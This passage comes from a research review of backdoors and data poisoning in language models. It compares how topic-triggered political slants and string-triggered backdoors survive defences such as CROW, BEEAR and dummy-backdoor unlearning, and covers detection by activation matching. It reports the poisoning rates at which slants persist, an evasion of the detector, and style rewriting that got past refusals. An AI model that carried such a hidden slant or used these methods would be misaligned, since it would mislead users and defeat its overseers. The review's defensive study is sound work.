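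| DPO | Topic | Llama 2 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| CBA | Words | Llama 2 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| EmbedX | Words | Llama 2 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

The VPI and plain fine-tuning backdoors had the same trigger and payload, yet CROW made the VPI model more hostile and removed the other backdoor, so the kind of trigger can't explain the different results. The most obvious remaining difference is that GPT-4 wrote the training answers for VPI, while Llama 2 wrote its own for plain fine-tuning. Llama 2's hostile answers were probably close to what it could already write, so learning them may have taken only a small change to the weights, which CROW could easily undo. Learning GPT-4's answers may have taken a larger change. VPI also ran on its inventors' code and settings, which could matter as much.

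Das and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. At full poisoning, CROW lowered the score for plain fine-tuning from 0.44 to 0.12 and for CBA from 0.33 to 0.14, while the original model scored 0.12. They did not run VPI on this model, so the evidence that VPI survives CROW comes only from the smaller one. Training CBA on GPT-4's answers and testing it against CROW could separate the effect of the trigger from the effect of who wrote the answers.

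Among the hostile topic attacks, those that produced more negativity before a defence also tended to leave more afterwards. The correlation was r = 0.70, which would account for about half the variation, but much of it may come from VPI, which was both the strongest attack and the most resistant. Plain fine-tuning at full poisoning is a clear exception to the trend.

VPI's results at different poisoning rates say more about strength. These are averages over the three topics.

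| Poisoning rate | Basic, no defence | Basic, after CROW | Joined, no defence | Joined, after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 33% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 100% | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

More poison did not make the model more hostile before the defence, but after CROW it did, at every step and in both forms. Yan and colleagues' plateau had left open whether further poison makes a slant last longer, and in this experiment it did. A test of the finished model would miss this difference because the models looked alike before cleaning. It is unclear why CROW sometimes raised the score above its starting point.

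At a poisoning rate of 5%, which an outside attacker might manage, VPI kept 72% of its effect after CROW in the basic form and 55% in the joined form. CBA and plain fine-tuning had barely changed the model at that rate, so CROW had nothing to remove. The highest score of any attack at 5%, 0.61 for DPO on Biden, came from a model that scored 0.21 on MMLU, which is worse than guessing, so its hostility was probably part of a more general breakdown.

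These results also don't show how well a topic backdoor would survive ordinary use. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents doesn't add a consistency penalty or use a second model. CROW involves further training, but its penalty was designed to disrupt backdoors, and it reduced the models' abilities far more than a company would accept from routine fine-tuning.

### Hostility took hold and praise did not

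Das and colleagues trained every attack for praise as well as hostility, and the praise results were weak throughout. The best average score was 0.11, only 0.02 below the original model's. They offer two explanations, one of which Yan and colleagues also gave. The first is that the original model was already favourable, so there was little room for increase. The second is that praise is harder to learn, which they tested by measuring the probability the original model assigned to each kind of training answer.

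One measure was perplexity. A perplexity of 6 means that the model was, on average, as unsure of each token as if it were choosing among six equally likely ones. The other was the likelihood margin:

margin = log p(hostile answer) − log p(favourable answer)

| Topic | Perplexity of favourable answers | Perplexity of hostile answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 6.07 | 5.59 | 9.77 |
| Joe Biden | 7.24 | 5.39 | 18.89 |
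| OpenAI | 7.53 | 6.03 | 21.52 |

On both measures, the hostile answers were closer to what the model would write anyway, so training had to change the model less. The margin is weaker evidence because, as defined, it sums log probabilities over the whole answer, so it would also be positive if the favourable answers were just longer.

Oddly, the model assigns higher probability to hostile answers than to favourable ones, even though its own answers score only 0.13 for negativity. Perhaps a chat model mostly keeps its usual measured style when it has to criticise somebody, but departs further from it when it praises effusively. The paper doesn't examine this.

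The scoring may explain more of the result than perplexity does. GPT-5-nano rated how negative each answer was, with 0 meaning not negative at all. A neutral answer and a glowing one can both score close to 0, so an attack could make a model much more flattering without changing the score much. Yan and colleagues counted positive answers instead, and found that VPI doubled them on the topic of abortion. The newer study is therefore poor evidence that praise is hard to implant.

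It is also poor evidence about removing praise, because the scale had detected so little of it. After CROW, some models trained for praise became more negative than the original. With the basic DPO attack, the score went from 0.15 to 0.19. Das and colleagues call this over-correction, which suggests that the defence planted the opposite bias. General damage to the models is at least as likely an explanation, because they scored only about 0.3 on MMLU after CROW.

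### Whether meanings are stored more diffusely than strings

Das and colleagues give a reason to expect topic backdoors to last. They suggest that training on a word trigger mostly changes the weights connected with that word, so a small local repair can undo the backdoor. A topic trigger is spread over the whole prompt, so training has to change the model more broadly. A topic backdoor would then be harder to remove, and removing it would do more damage.

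They did not look inside their models to test the idea, which their results only partly support. In the basic form, CROW reduced the model's ability about as much for VPI, the topic backdoor that survived it, as for the word backdoors. The loss was largest for the plain fine-tuning backdoor, but CROW removed that backdoor completely. Only the joined form of VPI showed both predicted effects, with the model staying hostile while its MMLU score fell from 0.46 to 0.33.

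Two studies have traced how a string trigger works inside a model, which tests the claim about words. Both used Gaperon, a family of French and English models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pre-training. A sequence of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to another language.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the attention heads involved when a trigger makes a model switch languages. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a model has hundreds of them. They ran the model on text with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more probable the new language became. They then used a similar procedure to find the heads that respond to ordinary French or German text.

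Depending on the model and language, three to six of the ten most important trigger heads were also among the ten most important language heads, far more than chance would produce. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger uses components the model already has. Disabling the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger, so a defender who removed those heads would also damage the model's German. Prediction of French text barely worsened in the two larger models, perhaps because Gaperon's training included so much French.

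Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 32-layer, 8-billion-parameter model. About ten heads in the early layers gather the trigger's nine tokens into the last position of the input. No single head contributed more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together contributed 20–25%. In the layers between these and the last, a classifier trained to tell French activations from English ones detected almost no French. The last layer turns the signal into French words and accounts for about 63% of the effect.

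Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels in a form unrelated to the model's normal representation of French, but they note that the normal representation is itself poorly defined in the same layers. They have firmer evidence that the signal is present at every layer. Corrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch to French, although it also hurt the model's general ability.

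Five of the six possible orders of the string's three words worked at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, a full reversal, worked 70% of the time. Shuffling the pieces of the words destroyed the effect. The model seems to recognise each word and add up the matches, which is closer to detecting a set of words than to matching an exact string.

A backdoor triggered by a fixed string can therefore be spread over many components and entangled with useful abilities. This weakens the conjecture's claim about words, but its claim about topics remains untested because neither study traced a topic trigger. The Gaperon backdoors also came from pre-training, whereas Das and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model, and a few epochs of fine-tuning might produce a more local change.

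### Removing one backdoor by removing another

If different backdoors rely on some of the same mechanisms, a defender could damage an unknown backdoor by planting a known one and then training the model to remove it, as Huang and colleagues did with tool-using agents. Iwahana and colleagues turned this into a general defence, in which the defender plants a "dummy" backdoor with the payload they fear.

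The study fine-tuned three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The trigger was a random string, Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure, so the study did not test topics or entities. The dummy trigger was a made-up word, and 200 examples were enough to plant it and another 200 to remove it. The table gives the percentage of 99 harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B did not refuse when the original trigger was present. BEEAR is a defence that works much like latent adversarial training.

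| Defence | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 93 | 78 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58 | 88 | 24 |
| Setting half of the added weights to zero | 75 | 92 | 71 |
| CROW | 76 | 91 | 77 |
| BEEAR | 8 | 59 | 16 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1 | 7 | 2 |

CROW had little effect on any of the triggers here, including the string, although it had removed most of CBA's effect in Das and colleagues' experiment. Its success therefore depends heavily on the payload, the model or the settings. BEEAR worked well on the string trigger but cut the model's score for helpful answers from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The dummy backdoor barely changed that score.

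The style backdoor looks the most persistent in every row. Under fine-tuning on refusals, it kept 95% of its success rate, compared with 69% for the string and 31% for the sentence structure. The payload, model and training stage were the same for all three, but a doubtful baseline weakens the evidence that style triggers last. In a separate test, the researchers rewrote harmful requests in biblical style and gave them to models that had never seen a biblical trigger. A Llama model whose only backdoor was the random string complied with 86% of them, but with only 5% of the plain versions.

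Rewriting the requests in Shakespearean style seems to have been enough to get past the model's refusals, or to have garbled the requests so badly that there was little left to refuse. The researchers used a small, old model (GPT-2) for the rewriting and counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. They don't report how often a model without the Shakespearean backdoor would comply with Shakespearean requests. If that figure is close to 86%, most of the apparent 93% success rate was not due to the backdoor, and a high rate after cleaning is not evidence that the backdoor persisted.

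To find out why the dummy method works, Iwahana and colleagues measured what each trigger changes inside the model. For a trigger t and a layer ℓ, they averaged over many prompts x:

change(t, ℓ) = average of [activations for x with t − activations for x alone]

They then used cosine similarity to compare the changes for pairs of triggers. In the early layers, the similarity varied from pair to pair. From the middle layers on, it was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, and 0.6 to 0.8 for a string paired with a style or a sentence structure. This suggests that the type of trigger matters mainly in the early layers, where the model recognises it, and that the later layers, which produce the payload, work in much the same way whatever the trigger.

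Two triggers that produce harmful answers might look similar only because their answers are similar. The researchers checked this with an adversarial suffix, a string that an algorithm had optimised to break the model's refusals without any training. In 16 cases where the suffix and the triggers produced nearly identical answers, the changes caused by the suffix resembled those caused by the triggers less than the two triggers' changes resembled each other. Similar answers therefore don't fully explain the resemblance between the triggers, though 16 cases is a small sample.

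The method failed when the payloads differed. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user barely affected an unknown one that made it comply with harmful requests. This fits the idea of shared later layers, and it limits the defence, because the defender has to guess the payload. A company worried about jailbreaks can do that, but it is less clear what dummy would suit a model suspected of favouring somebody. The insult in this study was a fixed phrase at the start of each answer, which is very different from a slanted argument.

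Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that removing a backdoor can sometimes carry over to backdoors with other payloads. They planted eight backdoors at once in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters by resuming pre-training. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. The payloads came in four pairs: a switch to French or German, a positive or negative description, a fixed sentence naming Bob or Alice, and text all in capitals or all in lower case.

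They then removed one backdoor at a time by training on web text in which the trigger appeared in 1% of the samples and the text continued normally. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the backdoors that changed letter case. Removing other backdoors hardly affected the fixed-sentence backdoors, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others.

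As a control, Bouger and colleagues trained the same models on the same amount of web text without triggers, about 84 million tokens, and the backdoors worked as well as before. Ordinary forgetting therefore does not explain why removing one backdoor also affected others in the other runs. The researchers also compared how each removal changed the activations throughout the model, and report that removal can carry over from one backdoor to another when removing them requires similar changes.

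This study used string triggers for its opinion payloads, so it doesn't show whether removing a string backdoor would also remove a topic one. Iwahana and colleagues' results suggest that it might if both have the same payload. One could test this on a model with VPI by planting a dummy backdoor that makes the model hostile after a made-up word, removing that backdoor, and then asking the model about Joe Biden.

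### Finding a topic through its neighbours

A defender who finds the trigger can remove the backdoor more easily, because she can then write clean examples that contain it. A topic may be easier to find than an arbitrary string, because related topics can lead her to it, while nothing resembles an arbitrary string closely enough to do so.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, built a detector for hidden behaviours. They fine-tune a public model, which they assume to be clean, until its activations match the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then give both models a much wider range of prompts and look for prompts on which the activations still differ.

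The researchers tested eight models with backdoors, four triggered by meaning and four by literal text. One of the meaning triggers was an obsessive declaration of love for Harry Potter, which made the model reply with a quotation from Voldemort. Merely mentioning the books did not count as the trigger. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the test prompts, in 518 groups of ten, without knowing about any backdoor. The researchers scored each group by how many standard deviations it was from an ordinary group.

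The group about Harry Potter in general scored 6.1, and the group about obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7. Neither group would have produced the payload, and the training data had included near misses to teach the model not to respond to them. Only the trigger produced the payload, but related topics also showed traces of the backdoor in the activations. A topic backdoor that passes every leakage test might therefore still be visible in the model's activations.

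When the trigger string was in the prompt, literal backdoors left traces no fainter than those of meaning backdoors. On held-out triggers, the four meaning backdoors scored 7 to 204 and the four literal ones 15 to 205. If topic backdoors were stored much more diffusely, their triggers might have been harder to pick out, but these scores give little sign of a general difference. The two kinds differ in what a defender can do without the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues state that nearby prompts provide little help with an arbitrary memorised string, and they don't expect the method to find it from ordinary text.

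They also tried to evade their own detector by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. The strongest version of this training weakened the signal, and the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 86th among the 518. It also weakened the backdoor, so the model produced the payload on only 13% of triggered prompts instead of all of them. They tested only one backdoor, so a different evasion method or trigger might work better.

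The method was much less sensitive to slants in released models. On prompts about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, which Chinese models sometimes avoid, Qwen2.5 scored 5.0 but DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model scored only 0.9, well inside the normal range. The researchers note that such a difference may come from any part of a developer's training and doesn't show that anyone installed it on purpose. The figures for planted backdoors may also overstate how well the method works, because a few of the 518 groups were chosen to lie close to the triggers and all the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.
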